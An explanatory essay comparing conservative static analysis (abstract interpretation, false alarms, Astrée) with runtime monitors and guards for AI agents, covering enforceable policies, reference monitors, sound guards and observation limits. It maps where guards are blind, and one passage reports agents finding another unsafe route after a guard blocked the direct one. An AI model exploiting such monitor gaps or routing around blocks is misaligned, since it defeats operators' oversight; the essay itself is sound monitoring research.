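# Conservative Static Analysis as a Model for What AI Monitors Can Guarantee

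## How conservative static analysis works and why it raises false alarms

Static analysis automatically examines a program's text to determine what the program can do, without running it. A conservative static analyser never clears a program that can break its specification, the stated requirement on the program's behaviour. As a result, it also raises alarms on some programs that always meet their specifications. Much of the theory behind such tools is called abstract interpretation, which the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Engineers have used Astrée, an analyser based on this theory, to check the flight-control software of commercial airliners for run-time errors such as numerical overflow.

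Monitoring AI agents involves a related tradeoff. A monitor reads the commands an agent is about to run and clears, flags or blocks them, and its users need to know how far they can trust a clearance. Static analysis is a good place to start on that problem because it deals with small objects and its guarantees are mathematically proven.

A two-line program illustrates most of the theory. It sets x to −1 or 1, depending on some input, and then computes 10/x. The specification is that the program never divides by zero. The program meets this specification, but a standard analyser that describes each variable by an interval of numbers still raises an alarm.

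### What a program can do, and why no analyser can always tell

The concrete semantics of a program is the full set of behaviours it can produce, on every input and in every environment. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) models a program as a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation that links each state to its possible successors. A state is a snapshot of the whole memory. An execution is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the relation. A state may have several successors, which lets the model account for sensor readings, files and anything else outside the program's control. The example program has two executions, one through x = −1 and one through x = 1.

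A proof often needs less information than this. To show that a program never reaches an error, it is enough to collect the states it can reach and check that none is bad. But the set of reachable states does not record their order, which some specifications depend on. Bertrane and colleagues use a toy system that starts in state a, moves to b, and from b either stays or moves to c. In every execution, b comes before c. The reachable set {a, b, c} is not enough to prove this, because it is also compatible with an execution that goes straight from a to c. The system meets the specification, and the proof fails only because the set omits the order of the states.

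No analyser can always finish and be right about every program, both those it clears and those it rejects. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose, for example, that an analyser could always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. Take any program P that contains no division, and add the instruction 1/0 to the end. The extended program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so the analyser could tell whether any such P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for static analysers and verifiers.

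Any tool for such problems fails on infinitely many cases, according to Cousot and Cousot (2014), who count as failure a wrong answer, a computation that never ends, or an appeal to a human for help. If an analyser gave no answer on only a finite number of programs, its designers could in principle put the right answers for those programs in a table, and the result would be the ideal analyser, which is impossible. Designers can, however, choose how their tool fails. Cousot (2021), in *Abstract interpretation*, sorts verification methods this way: some tools give incorrect proofs, some handle only easy classes of program, some run out of time or memory, some need a person to guide them, and conservative static analysers always finish and are always correct but may be inconclusive.

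Such an analyser outputs either "yes", meaning that the program satisfies its specification, or "don't know", meaning that it may or may not. An alarm means only "don't know". Bertrane and colleagues accept that their analysers will return "don't know" on infinitely many correct programs, but point out that the analysers also prove infinitely many programs correct and never pass an incorrect one. Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, a post on the blog of the C analyser Frama-C, argues that the theorem is not a worry in practice, because nobody wants to analyse arbitrary programs and a few occasional false alarms do not make a tool unusable.

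### Abstraction and concretisation

A program may have infinitely many behaviours, so an analyser works with simplified descriptions of them rather than listing each one. The set of descriptions it can use is called its abstract domain. The interval domain, for example, describes each variable by a lower and an upper bound on its value.

Two functions connect behaviours with descriptions. Abstraction, written α, takes a set of concrete values to its description. For intervals, α(X) = [min X, max X]. Concretisation, written γ, goes the other way and gives all the values that a description allows, so that γ([l, h]) is the set of whole numbers from l to h. The two functions form a Galois connection when, for every set of values X and every description Y,

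α(X) ≤ Y if and only if X ⊆ γ(Y).

The sign ≤ means "is at least as precise as", so [0, 3] ≤ [0, 10] because the smaller interval is more precise. The description of a set X is at least as precise as a description Y exactly when Y covers everything in X.

If Y is α(X), the left side is trivially true, so the right side, X ⊆ γ(α(X)), is true as well. This means that converting a set to its description and back never loses a member, though it may add some. If any other description Y covers X, the right side holds, so α(X) ≤ Y. α(X) is therefore the best description of X that the domain contains. Some useful domains have no best descriptions. For example, there is no smallest polygon around a disc, because adding another side can always make the polygon fit more closely. Designers of such domains work with γ alone and lose only the guarantee of a best description.

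For the example program, X is {−1, 1}. The best interval for X is [−1, 1], and γ([−1, 1]) is {−1, 0, 1}. No execution of the program produces the zero, which comes from describing X as an interval.

The analyser also has to work out how each of the program's instructions changes a description. For each concrete operation F, such as adding 1 to x, it needs an abstract counterpart F♯ that works on descriptions. This counterpart must satisfy F(γ(Y)) ⊆ γ(F♯(Y)) for every description Y, which means that the new description must allow every value the real operation can produce from values that Y allows. For adding 1, the best counterpart raises both bounds by 1. Bertrane and colleagues note that a counterpart that always returns [−∞, +∞] also meets the requirement. It loses all information about x, though. The hard part of building an analyser is meeting the requirement while keeping enough information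 to prove something.

### Soundness, completeness and the false alarm

R is the set of values or states that the program produces, A is the description that the analyser computes, and Spec is the set that the specification permits. If every abstract operation meets the requirement above, then R ⊆ γ(A), which means that A over-approximates the program's behaviour. The analyser clears the program when γ(A) ⊆ Spec, and the two inclusions together give R ⊆ Spec. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning that the real behaviour fits the specification whenever the abstract result does.

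R may lie inside Spec while γ(A) extends outside it, and then the analyser raises a false alarm. This happens with 10/x because the real values of x are −1 and 1, but the interval also includes 0, the one value the specification forbids.

An analyser with a different domain can avoid this false alarm. Bertrane and colleagues describe a refinement of intervals that uses one interval for a variable's negative values and another for its values from zero upwards. This refinement represents {−1, 1} as [−1, −1] and [1, 1]. Neither interval contains zero, so the analyser raises no alarm about the division. Parity would also work, because both values are odd and zero is even.

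| Abstract domain | Description of {−1, 1} | Values it allows | Verdict on 10/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | any integer | every integer | False alarm |
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | −1, 0, 1 | False alarm |
| Intervals split at zero | [−1, −1] and [1, 1] | −1, 1 | Cleared |
| Parity | odd | every odd integer | Cleared |

The four rows use the same program and specification but different analysers. The parity row also shows that which impossible values a description allows matters more than how many. The interval causes an alarm even though it allows only one value that x never takes, whereas "odd" allows infinitely many and causes none.

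No cleverer rule for reading the interval could avoid the false alarm. Suppose the program is changed so that x may also be 0. The real values are now {−1, 0, 1} and the program can crash, but the best interval is still [−1, 1]. An analyser that uses only the interval can't distinguish the two programs, so if it cleared the safe one, it would also clear the unsafe one. If it must never clear an unsafe program, it has to raise an alarm on both. Avoiding the false alarm requires a richer description of the values of x. Cousot makes the same point about false alarms in general, saying that the only solution is to refine the analysis so that it takes more properties into account.

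An analysis can also lose information partway through a computation, even when its domain could describe the final result exactly. *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing by the absolute value of x, where x is −7 or 7. The absolute value is always 7, which the interval [7, 7] describes exactly. But the analyser starts from the best interval for the input, [−7, 7], and so computes [0, 7] for the absolute value. Because that interval includes 0, the analyser raises a false alarm about division by zero. Every other sound interval analysis of the operation does the same, since this one is already the most precise possible. The false alarm does not occur when the inputs all have the same sign, as in {1, 3, 6} or {−2, −5}. Campion and colleagues prove more generally that, for programs that preserve or reverse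 the order of their inputs, a fully precise analysis exists over a family of domains that includes intervals.

An analysis is complete when it loses nothing that matters and so raises no false alarms, but the literature defines completeness in more than one way. Bertrane and colleagues give two definitions, R = γ(A) and the weaker α(R) = A. The interval analysis of 10/x satisfies the weaker one, because [−1, 1] is the best interval available, but it still raises a false alarm. Campion and colleagues define completeness relative to a specification, which is more useful for judging verdicts. Under their definition, the analyser clears the program if and only if the program satisfies the specification. Their formula assumes that the domain can express the specification exactly, and intervals cannot express "not zero". The smallest interval containing all the non-zero integers is the entire number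 line, so an analyser that only compared its result with that interval would clear every program. The test for 10/x therefore has to be whether the interval contains 0.

A proof that an analyser is complete gives grounds for confidence that its alarms point to real errors, which is why Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato look for such proofs in *Analyzing Program Analyses*. Without one, an alarm shows only that the analyser failed to prove the property it was checking.

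Over-approximating enlarges the set of behaviours that must fit inside the specification, so the analyser clears fewer programs. Every program it clears is safe, and any safe program it does not clear is a false alarm. An analyser that raises an alarm on every program is sound but useless.

### Loops

In a program without loops, the analyser can step through the instructions once. A loop may run any number of times, so the analyser needs one description that covers every pass. It looks for a fixpoint, a description that another pass through the loop leaves unchanged. The concrete semantics is also a fixpoint. In the toy system with states a, b and c, the computation of reachable states starts with {a}. Adding successors gives {a, b}, then {a, b, c}. Another round adds nothing, so the set is complete.

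With intervals the rounds may never end. For a program that sets x to 1 and then adds 2 to it forever, the successive intervals are [1, 1], [1, 3], [1, 5] and so on without limit. Widening forces the sequence to stop. It compares two successive intervals and replaces an upper bound that has risen with +∞ and a lower bound that has fallen with −∞. Here the lower bound stays at 1 and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3, so widening gives [1, +∞), which the next round leaves unchanged. The analysis stays sound because widening can only enlarge the interval.

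Widening can also enlarge the range too much. If the same loop runs only while x is less than 100, then x never exceeds 99 inside the loop, but widening still gives [1, +∞). An analyser that stopped there would raise a false alarm on the specification "x stays below 100 inside the loop". Bertrane and colleagues follow widening with narrowing, a second series of rounds that uses the program's own tests to replace infinite bounds with finite ones where possible. In this case it recovers [1, 99]. Narrowing does not always recover the lost precision, and with widening a more precise analyser can sometimes produce a worse result. Loops therefore cause false alarms in addition to those caused by the limits of what the domain can express.

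### Opposite uses of the word "sound"

In abstract interpretation, an analyser is sound if its clearances are reliable. People who build bug finders can just as naturally call a tool sound if its bug reports are reliable. An analyser that alarms on everything is sound in the first sense but not the second, and the reverse is true of a tool that reports only crashes it has reproduced. Cuoq mentions that "sound" and "complete" may swap meanings. "False positive" and "false negative" also vary in meaning. Bertrane and colleagues associate soundness with the absence of false negatives, which makes a false alarm a false positive, while Cousot labels a false alarm a "false negative" in lecture slides. The right label depends on whether a positive result means "found an error" or "proved the program correct".

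Claims about AI monitors that use these terms can cause the same confusion. Calling a monitor "sound" might mean that everything it lets through is acceptable, or that everything it blocks is unacceptable. From here on, "sound" has only the first meaning.

### Analysers and monitors

An analyser examines a program before it runs and covers all its executions, while a monitor watches one execution as it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studies monitors that observe the steps of a running system and stop it when it is about to break a policy. By his definition, such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later, what it might have done instead, or the full set of its possible executions. The definition excludes compilers and theorem provers, which work from the program's text.

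The expression 10/x shows the difference. A monitor placed just before the division can read the actual value of x. If it is 1, the monitor lets the division go ahead, without needing intervals or raising a false alarm. But this shows only that the division is safe in that run. If the program has a third, rare input that sets x to 0, a sound analyser raises an alarm before anyone installs the program. The monitor may run for years without incident and then halt the program mid-task, which could itself be disastrous in an aircraft.

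Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor of this kind to enforce it. The policy must judge each execution on its own, without reference to others. If it rejects the beginning of an execution, it must also reject every continuation, because the system might stop at that point. Every execution that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and informally they require that some bad thing never happens. An example is "Send no message after reading a file." The monitor needs a single bit of memory to record whether the system has read a file yet, and it halts the system at the first attempt to send after that.

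Other policies fail the conditions. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what it would have output had the secret been different, which a single execution does not show. A requirement that every user eventually gets access to a resource also fails, because access might still come at the next step, however long the wait has been. Setting a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that Schneider's conditions give only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. No monitor can enforce some safety properties, because it must also be able to compute the verdict in time.

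A monitor that cannot enforce a policy exactly can still enforce a stricter one. To prevent leaks, it might forbid all messages after any secret has been read, including harmless ones. Schneider says that monitors which purport to stop information flow work this way, and that the stricter policy may rule out executions that break no rule. The strictest possible policy permits no executions at all. As with conservative static analysis, clearance stays reliable, but some acceptable behaviour is rejected.

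Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two often-confused reasons a monitor can fail. It may lack the computing power to work out the answer from the information it has, in which case a better monitor might succeed. Or it may never observe the events that matter, in which case no monitor with the same view of the system can enforce the policy, however powerful it is. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds that a monitor can observe some actions it can't prevent. For example, it can detect that a deadline has passed but can't stop time from passing. For an AI agent, the difference between weak reasoning and missing observations is likely to matter a good deal, because replacing the monitor with a more capable model helps only with weak reasoning.

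### The reference monitor

Computer security has had its own account of a trustworthy monitor since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, but it feared that a malicious user with legitimate access would write programs to get at other people's data. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for an Air Force panel, Anderson (1972) proposed building secure systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

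Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

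Anderson (1972) explains in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the mechanism must be small enough to be proved correct. Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, an entry in a current catalogue of security controls, still repeats the three requirements almost word for word.

The requirements for a reference monitor were hard to meet in 1972. Anderson applies them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole operating system is counted as the reference monitor, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It also failed to resist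 tampering, since a number of teams had already broken in.

Anderson has little faith in such break-in exercises as evidence of security. Any flaw a team finds is real, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown. A failed attack, like a passing program test, covers only the cases someone tried.

The three requirements apply only to the mechanism and not to its list of permissions, which an outside authority supplies. A flawless reference monitor will enforce a bad list as reliably as a good one. Anderson also excludes identifying users, physically protecting the machine and securing its communications from the concept, and assumes that the hardware works. So a monitor can meet Anderson's requirements and still be useless for judging whether an action was harmful, just as an analyser can be sound for "never divides by zero" without showing whether 10/x was the right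 thing to compute.

None of this work was about AI agents, and extending it to them raises two questions. The first is whether people may conclude from a monitor's clearance that the agent's behaviour satisfies the specification, that this run has satisfied it so far, or only that this monitor flagged nothing. The second is whether a rule for AI systems should be defined by the monitor's verdict at all. The program that computes 10/x complies with a rule against dividing by zero but violates a rule against whatever the interval analyser rejects. If the rule named the analyser with split intervals instead, the same program would comply.

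## First view: a violation is a fact about behaviour, and the monitor can only rule it out

The first of four views about how to define a violation is that it is a fact about what a system does. On this view, the program that computes 10/x complied with the rule "never divide by zero" whichever analyser checked it. Switching from plain intervals to split ones changed only what people could show about the program. A sound monitor can rule out a violation by clearing the system, but an alarm means only that the monitor could not clear it.

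Much of the theory of monitoring depends on defining the rule independently of the monitor. Schneider defines a security policy as a condition on the set of executions a system can have, and requires that this definition not depend on the monitors he studies. Otherwise his result about which policies monitors can enforce would be "a tautology, hence uninteresting". Similarly, if a violation were whatever the monitor rejects, no monitor could raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and it would make no sense to ask how good a monitor is.

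The settings of Astrée, the analyser for flight-control software, follow the same division. Bertrane and colleagues describe one group of settings that alters the concrete semantics, such as whether an integer overflow counts as an error. An engineer who stops counting overflows as errors changes the rule. Another group alters only the abstraction, for example by switching an abstract domain on or off, which affects the running time and the number of false alarms but not the rule.

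This view also makes disagreements between monitors easy to resolve. Suppose two sound monitors check an action against the same rule, and one clears it while the other raises an alarm. The action is acceptable because a sound monitor cleared it, and the alarm shows only that the other monitor is less precise in this case. If each monitor defined its own violations, the action would be a violation under one but not the other, and someone would have to choose between them.

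Some researchers are now building this separation into monitors for AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the policies in existing defences for agents based on large language models are hard to audit or reuse because developers write each one afresh in application code. It proposes stating policies in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, and checking them with a separate, general-purpose engine. These works are about the policies of particular computer systems, and applying the distinction to rules that a regulator or a company sets for AI systems in general goes beyond them.

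### A policy and a separate acceptance test

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) treats the distinction for AI agents in the most detail. In its running example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her British passport. The agent checks her draft application and records "passed", meaning that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message is still in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but it is not evidence about the new one. The title comes from Magritte's painting of a pipe, which is not itself a pipe, just as a message that a draft is ready is not itself a ready draft.

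Alglave and Cousot describe a run of the agent as a sequence of recorded events. Each record includes the message, the component that produced it, the evidence it cites, the permissions behind it and the change to the world that it requests. The world also has its own state, which can change without being recorded. A component may be an ordinary program, an outside service or a neural network, and a network may give different outputs for the same input. In the example, the network can respond to the same context by proposing either that the checked draft is ready or that another draft is ready, with no evidence for the second. The monitor, which this section calls the guard, accepts the first proposal and rejects the second. It evaluates each output separately, so it doesn't need an account of how the network produced that output.

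Two conditions on a proposed event do most of the work. AllowedEvent is the policy, and it holds if the rule permits the event given the history so far and the state of the world. AcceptOK is the test that a guard has to apply before it lets the event through, and it has five parts:

- The event's message has a definite meaning, and the claims it makes have support.
- A reliable message backs every claim that the specification requires at this point.
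- The evidence the event cites exists, and no later event has invalidated it.
- The necessary permissions are on record.
- The specification permits the requested change to the world, and the stated result is the one the change really produces.

The acceptance test is adequate, in their terminology, if the policy allows every event that passes it. An event that fails an adequate test may still be allowed, just as a program that fails an interval analysis may still be safe.

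Someone has to prove adequacy for each application, and the passport example makes this too easy. Alglave and Cousot define the policy for marking a draft as ready to be the same as the third part of the acceptance test, the check on current evidence, so anything that passes the whole test satisfies the policy by definition. The example shows that the definitions are consistent with each other, but it gives no evidence that a policy written independently, in terms of what matters to Oma, would follow from the test as easily.

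### From single steps to whole runs

A guard checks one event at a time, while a rule usually concerns everything an agent does. Alglave and Cousot connect the two in Theorem 11.1. They count a run as satisfying the policy if AllowedEvent holds at every step the system controls. Steps by the user or the outside world add no condition.

By the first part of the theorem, any run that breaks the policy contains at least one controlled step that was not allowed. The violation first occurs at the earliest such step, which the guard could have stopped, so nothing Oma does on her own can create one.

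The second part gives the guarantee, which needs three assumptions. The guard accepts only events that pass AcceptOK. AcceptOK is adequate. And the records agree with what the components actually did, since a guard that reads false records can meet the other two assumptions and still let through something else. The first two assumptions form a chain:

guard accepts → AcceptOK holds → AllowedEvent holds.

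The chain applies to each controlled step in turn, so every run under the guard, however long, satisfies the policy. The argument has the same form as the soundness proof for a static analyser.

This guarantee covers the actions the system takes, but does not ensure that the world stays in a good state. For that, someone must also show that the steps outside the guard's control do no damage. A sequence of permitted actions may also produce a bad result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead, and that no system reliably ensures at scale that individually safe actions make a safe task. It also describes agents that found another unsafe route after a guard blocked the direct one. AllowedEvent can use the whole recorded history, so a policy can forbid such routes, but only those its author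 has thought of.

A guard can also meet the guarantee while stopping far too much. Researchers call a guard transparent if it leaves behaviour that satisfies the policy unchanged, and so raises no false alarms. Alglave and Cousot show that a guard that applies AcceptOK exactly stops an allowed step if and only if the step fails AcceptOK. Such a guard is transparent only if every allowed step passes AcceptOK, which is the converse of adequacy.

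This converse does not hold in the passport example. Suppose Oma edits the form and nothing records the edit. The policy depends on the recorded history, in which no event has invalidated the evidence for the old draft, so it allows the agent to mark that draft as ready. AcceptOK also depends on the state of the world, and it fails because the current draft is no longer the one the agent is asking to mark. The guard has raised a false alarm under the definitions. Most people would say the guard is right and the policy is badly written. Someone who holds the first view can agree, and would fix the policy. A rule defined by behaviour can still describe the wrong behaviour, and a sound guard for that rule does not protect against this.

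### What a guard can conclude from what it observes

AcceptOK depends on the true state of the world, but a guard receives only reports from certain services. Alglave and Cousot work out what the best possible guard would do with those reports.

Fix the history so far and the action the agent proposes. Let R be a set of worlds that includes every state the world could be in at this point. For each world w, let obs(w) be all the reports the guard would receive in w, and let A(w) be true if the action would pass AcceptOK in w. A guard is a function from observations to decisions. It is sound if, for every w in R, it accepts obs(w) only when A(w) is true.

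The guard they construct, called g\*, follows one rule:

g\*(o) = accept if and only if A(w) is true for every w in R with obs(w) = o.

The guard considers every possible world consistent with what it currently observes. It accepts the action if it is acceptable in all of them and refuses it otherwise. The paper's Theorem 11.3 establishes several facts about this guard.

The guard is sound. It accepts an action only if the action is acceptable in every world in R that produces the current observation, and the actual world is one of those worlds.

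No sound guard accepts an observation that g\* rejects. If a sound guard accepts an observation o, the action must be acceptable in every world of R that produces o, so g\* accepts o as well.

An exact guard, one that accepts every acceptable case and no others, is possible if and only if worlds that produce the same observation always call for the same decision. When an acceptable world and an unacceptable one produce the same observation, a guard must either accept both, which makes it unsound, or refuse both, which raises a false alarm in the acceptable one. This is a failure of observation in the sense of Hamlen and colleagues, so a more capable monitor would not help.

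Enlarging R can only remove acceptances. If an added world is unacceptable and produces an observation that g\* used to accept, g\* starts refusing that observation. Existing refusals remain because the worlds that caused them are still in the set. A designer who does not know exactly which worlds are possible can therefore include too many and keep the guard sound, but the guard will refuse more observations.

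The interval analysis of 10/x has the same structure. The interval [−1, 1] corresponds to the observation, and the sets of values {−1, 1} and {−1, 0, 1} correspond to worlds that look the same. Splitting intervals at zero distinguishes the two sets, much as an additional service would help a guard distinguish such worlds.

If R is a finite list and the acceptance test is computable, a program can build g\* by grouping the worlds that produce the same observation and testing every world in each group. The guard also accepts any observation that no listed world produces, because the action fails in no listed world with that observation. A cautious designer would make the guard refuse such observations, but that does not help if a world missing from the list produces the same observation as a listed one. Soundness therefore depends on the list being complete, and whether anyone can supply a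 complete list for an AI system is a separate problem.

### The passport example with two worlds

The agent has recorded that Oma chose the UK renewal route, that her picture and form passed their checks, and that she confirmed the draft. It now proposes to mark the draft as ready. The confirmed draft may still be the current one, in which case the action passes the acceptance test. But Oma may have since edited the form without any record of it, in which case the action fails.

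Two services could help the guard. The readiness service returns the same blank report in both worlds. The edit observer returns a blank report if the draft is unchanged and reports an edit otherwise.

| Services the guard can use | Report if the draft is unchanged | Report if Oma has edited it | What the best sound guard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness service | blank | blank | Refuses in both worlds |
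| Edit observer | blank | edit | Accepts if unchanged, refuses if edited |
| Both services | blank, blank | blank, edit | Accepts if unchanged, refuses if edited |

With only the readiness service, a sound guard has to refuse even if Oma has changed nothing. Studying the recorded history more closely would not help, because the history is the same in both worlds. As Alglave and Cousot point out, the designer learns from this calculation that the system needs another service. The edit observer alone is enough for this decision, although others may still need the readiness service.

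The guard's decision also depends on which worlds the designer lists. Suppose the designer forgot that Oma might edit the form and listed only the world where the draft is unchanged. With the readiness service alone, the guard would accept the blank report, because the action is acceptable in the only world listed. It would refuse if the designer added the world where Oma edits the form. Without that world, the guard will mark an outdated draft as ready whenever Oma makes an unrecorded edit.

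The argument for defining the rule by behaviour is strongest when Oma has changed nothing. With only the readiness service, the guard rejects the agent's attempt to mark the draft as ready. After someone installs the edit observer, the guard accepts the same action on the same draft. If a violation is whatever the guard rejects, then installing the observer turned a violation into compliance, though neither Oma nor the agent did anything differently. On the first view, the action was acceptable both times, but the guard could not verify this without the observer.

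### Refusing without finding a fault

A guard that stops an action often has to give a reason. Giving a sound reason, such as "the draft has changed since the last check", takes more information than refusing does. According to Alglave and Cousot, the reasons a guard can truthfully report from an observation are those that hold in every possible world that would produce that observation.

With only the readiness service, there is no such reason. The blank report is consistent with two worlds, and in one of them the draft is unchanged and the action fails no check. The guard can soundly withhold permission, but any specific fault it reported might be false. With the edit observer, the guard can determine that it is in the other world and truthfully report that the specification forbids the requested change.

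Theorem 11.4 shows that a guard that always either accepts soundly or rejects with a true reason exists if and only if each observation that g\* refuses has at least one reason that holds in every world that could produce it. This is a stronger condition than an exact guard requires. Two unacceptable worlds may produce the same observation but fail for different reasons, such as a missing permission in one and a forbidden change in the other. The guard correctly refuses in both but cannot identify which check failed.

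A log of refusals can therefore include both cases in which the guard established a fault and cases in which it lacked the information to accept. Counting all of them as violations would make an agent with poor sensors appear to misbehave more than an otherwise identical agent with good ones.

### Choosing what to observe

Because missing observations cause refusals, a designer may want to know the smallest set of services that makes an exact guard possible. Alglave and Cousot reduce this to a problem about all pairs of one acceptable world and one unacceptable world. A service separates a pair if its reports differ between the two worlds. A set of services is sufficient exactly when it contains, for every pair, at least one service that separates that pair.

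A program can easily check a proposed set of services by going through the pairs one by one, but finding the smallest set is hard. Even deciding whether some k services are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Theorem 11.5 proves this by translating from Set Cover, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. The translation creates a single unacceptable world, an acceptable world for each element, and a service for each set. Each service reports 1 in the worlds of its set's elements and 0 everywhere else. It therefore separates an acceptable world from the unacceptable one exactly when its set contains that world's element, so k services are enough exactly when k sets cover every element. This shows that the problem is NP-complete even when every service gives a yes-or-no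 report and only one world is unacceptable.

The result matters less for safety than it may seem, because a designer who picks too few services still gets a sound guard from g\*, though it makes some unnecessary refusals. Picking too many includes services the guard doesn't need. Repeatedly adding the service that separates the most remaining pairs is a fast way to find a sufficient set if there is one, though it may not be the smallest.

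Alglave and Cousot also wrote a software library to carry out the checks and tested it on small, invented cases. In one test with three valid and five invalid proposals, the full check admitted all three valid ones and none of the invalid ones. A check of permissions and recorded interfaces alone admitted four of the five invalid ones. Removing any single part of AcceptOK still let no invalid proposals through, because the other parts caught the same faults, so the test does not show that all five parts are necessary. The computation took a median of 93 microseconds for a history of 304 events. None of the trials used a live model. They show that the library computes what the theory prescribes, but they do not measure how often a guard like this would refuse acceptable actions in practice.

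### Rules that no guard can enforce exactly

If a rule is independent of the monitor, it may be impossible for any monitor to enforce. Schneider argued that a monitor that halts a system can enforce only safety properties, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. By the first part of Theorem 11.1, Alglave and Cousot's policies are safety properties with the added condition that the system controls the violating step.

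Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can hold actions back and insert them later. For example, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not a safety property, because the confirmation might still come after any finite wait. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both.

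*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that an agent that uses real tools may not have this option. It studies a gate that must decide about each action before it takes effect, when the effect may be irreversible. If the gate allows a payment, it cannot take the payment back if no confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with any run in which the confirmation would have come. Such a gate therefore cannot enforce the rule without stopping some compliant runs. Ray proves that these gates enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable histories they can recognise with the memory they have. Allowing a gate to replace one action with another does not enlarge this class.

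Hamlen and colleagues had already required that the monitor be able to compute its verdict. The policies a monitor can really enforce are those that satisfy Schneider's conditions and that a program rewriter can also enforce. A program rewriter changes a program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy. They also show that a static analyser that must correctly accept or reject every program in finite time can enforce only decidable properties. By Rice's theorem, no non-trivial property of what programs compute is decidable, so a sound analyser for such a property has to enforce something stricter than the stated rule.

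Alglave and Cousot's acceptance test has a similar limit. It counts a claim as established only if the claim follows from accepted facts and its negation does not. A written proof can show that the claim follows, but for systems with infinitely many rules or facts, no general procedure can show that the negation has no proof. A guard may therefore have all the observations it needs and still be unable to finish the calculation.

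The first view is consistent with these limits. "A confirmation must follow every payment" is a clear rule, and an auditor who reads the complete accounts for a closed period can find out whether anyone broke it. A rule that counted only what a gate rejects as a violation could not express this requirement exactly. But because of the limits, what a monitor enforces will often differ from a rule defined by behaviour, and the size of the difference depends on how much work people put into the monitor.

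### Removing Astrée's false alarms

Astrée is the best evidence that designers can make a conservative analyser's verdicts match a specification. Its first targets were two families of aircraft control programs. As Bertrane and colleagues describe them, a typical program has between 100,000 and 1 million lines of C and about 10,000 global variables, half of which hold floating-point numbers. The program reads the sensors, updates its state and sends commands to the actuators every 10 milliseconds for up to ten hours. The specification was the absence of run-time errors. Astrée reached zero false alarms on both families, and its analyses took between 2 and 53 hours on a single processor core.

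One refinement handles rounding errors, which can make a number drift slightly on each pass through the main loop. With plain intervals, widening sends the bound to infinity, and the analyser has to warn that the number might overflow. The designers added a domain that relates the size of the number to the count of passes. Ten hours at 100 passes a second makes 3.6 million passes. If each pass can enlarge the number by a factor of 1 + 10⁻⁷, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, the total growth is at most a factor of about 1.43. Even with small absolute errors included, this is usually far too little to cause an overflow, so the analyser no longer raises the alarm.

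This refinement let the analyser use the ten-hour limit without changing the aircraft's program or the meaning of "overflow". Engineers supply that limit as an assumption, which Astrée does not check, so the clearance covers only flights of up to ten hours.

This success took a lot of work on a narrow class of programs. A code generator had produced these programs from a higher-level description, so each consisted mostly of many copies of a few hand-written building blocks, and an improvement that removed a false alarm from one copy was likely to help with many others. Even so, building Astrée and fitting it to the first family took from 2001 to 2003. The second family was easier because many of the domains carried over. To analyse docking software for a European spacecraft, the team had to add a domain for quaternions, groups of four numbers that represent rotations. Astrée then analysed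 the 14,000-line program in under an hour, again with zero false alarms.

Astrée's team could choose which programs to serve, and Bertrane and colleagues say the designer's art is to make the tool succeed most often on the programs its users care about. An AI agent that writes shell commands, edits documents and answers e-mails does not produce variations on a few building blocks. Astrée also had an unusually clear specification, since the programming language largely settles what counts as a run-time error. Its success shows the gap between alarms and violations can close completely for one kind of software, but gives little reason to expect the same for general-purpose agents soon.

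### Who has to settle an unresolved alarm

Critics of behaviour-defined rules can object that nobody can decide them in the hard cases. Even if there is a fact about whether an action is a violation, that is little use to an operator who has to decide whether to allow it or a regulator who has to decide whether to punish it. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles e-mail and payments under three policies. It must not pay any recipient more than a set amount per day, which a gate can enforce by keeping a running total for each recipient. It must send nothing after the user withdraws access, which a gate can enforce with a single bit of memory. And it must not e-mail personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A fallible judge has to decide whether a message contains personal information, and Ray's exact result about gates assumes that such judgments are already correct.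 A fixed set of checks, such as those Java imposes on programs, at least gives an answer that everyone can look up.

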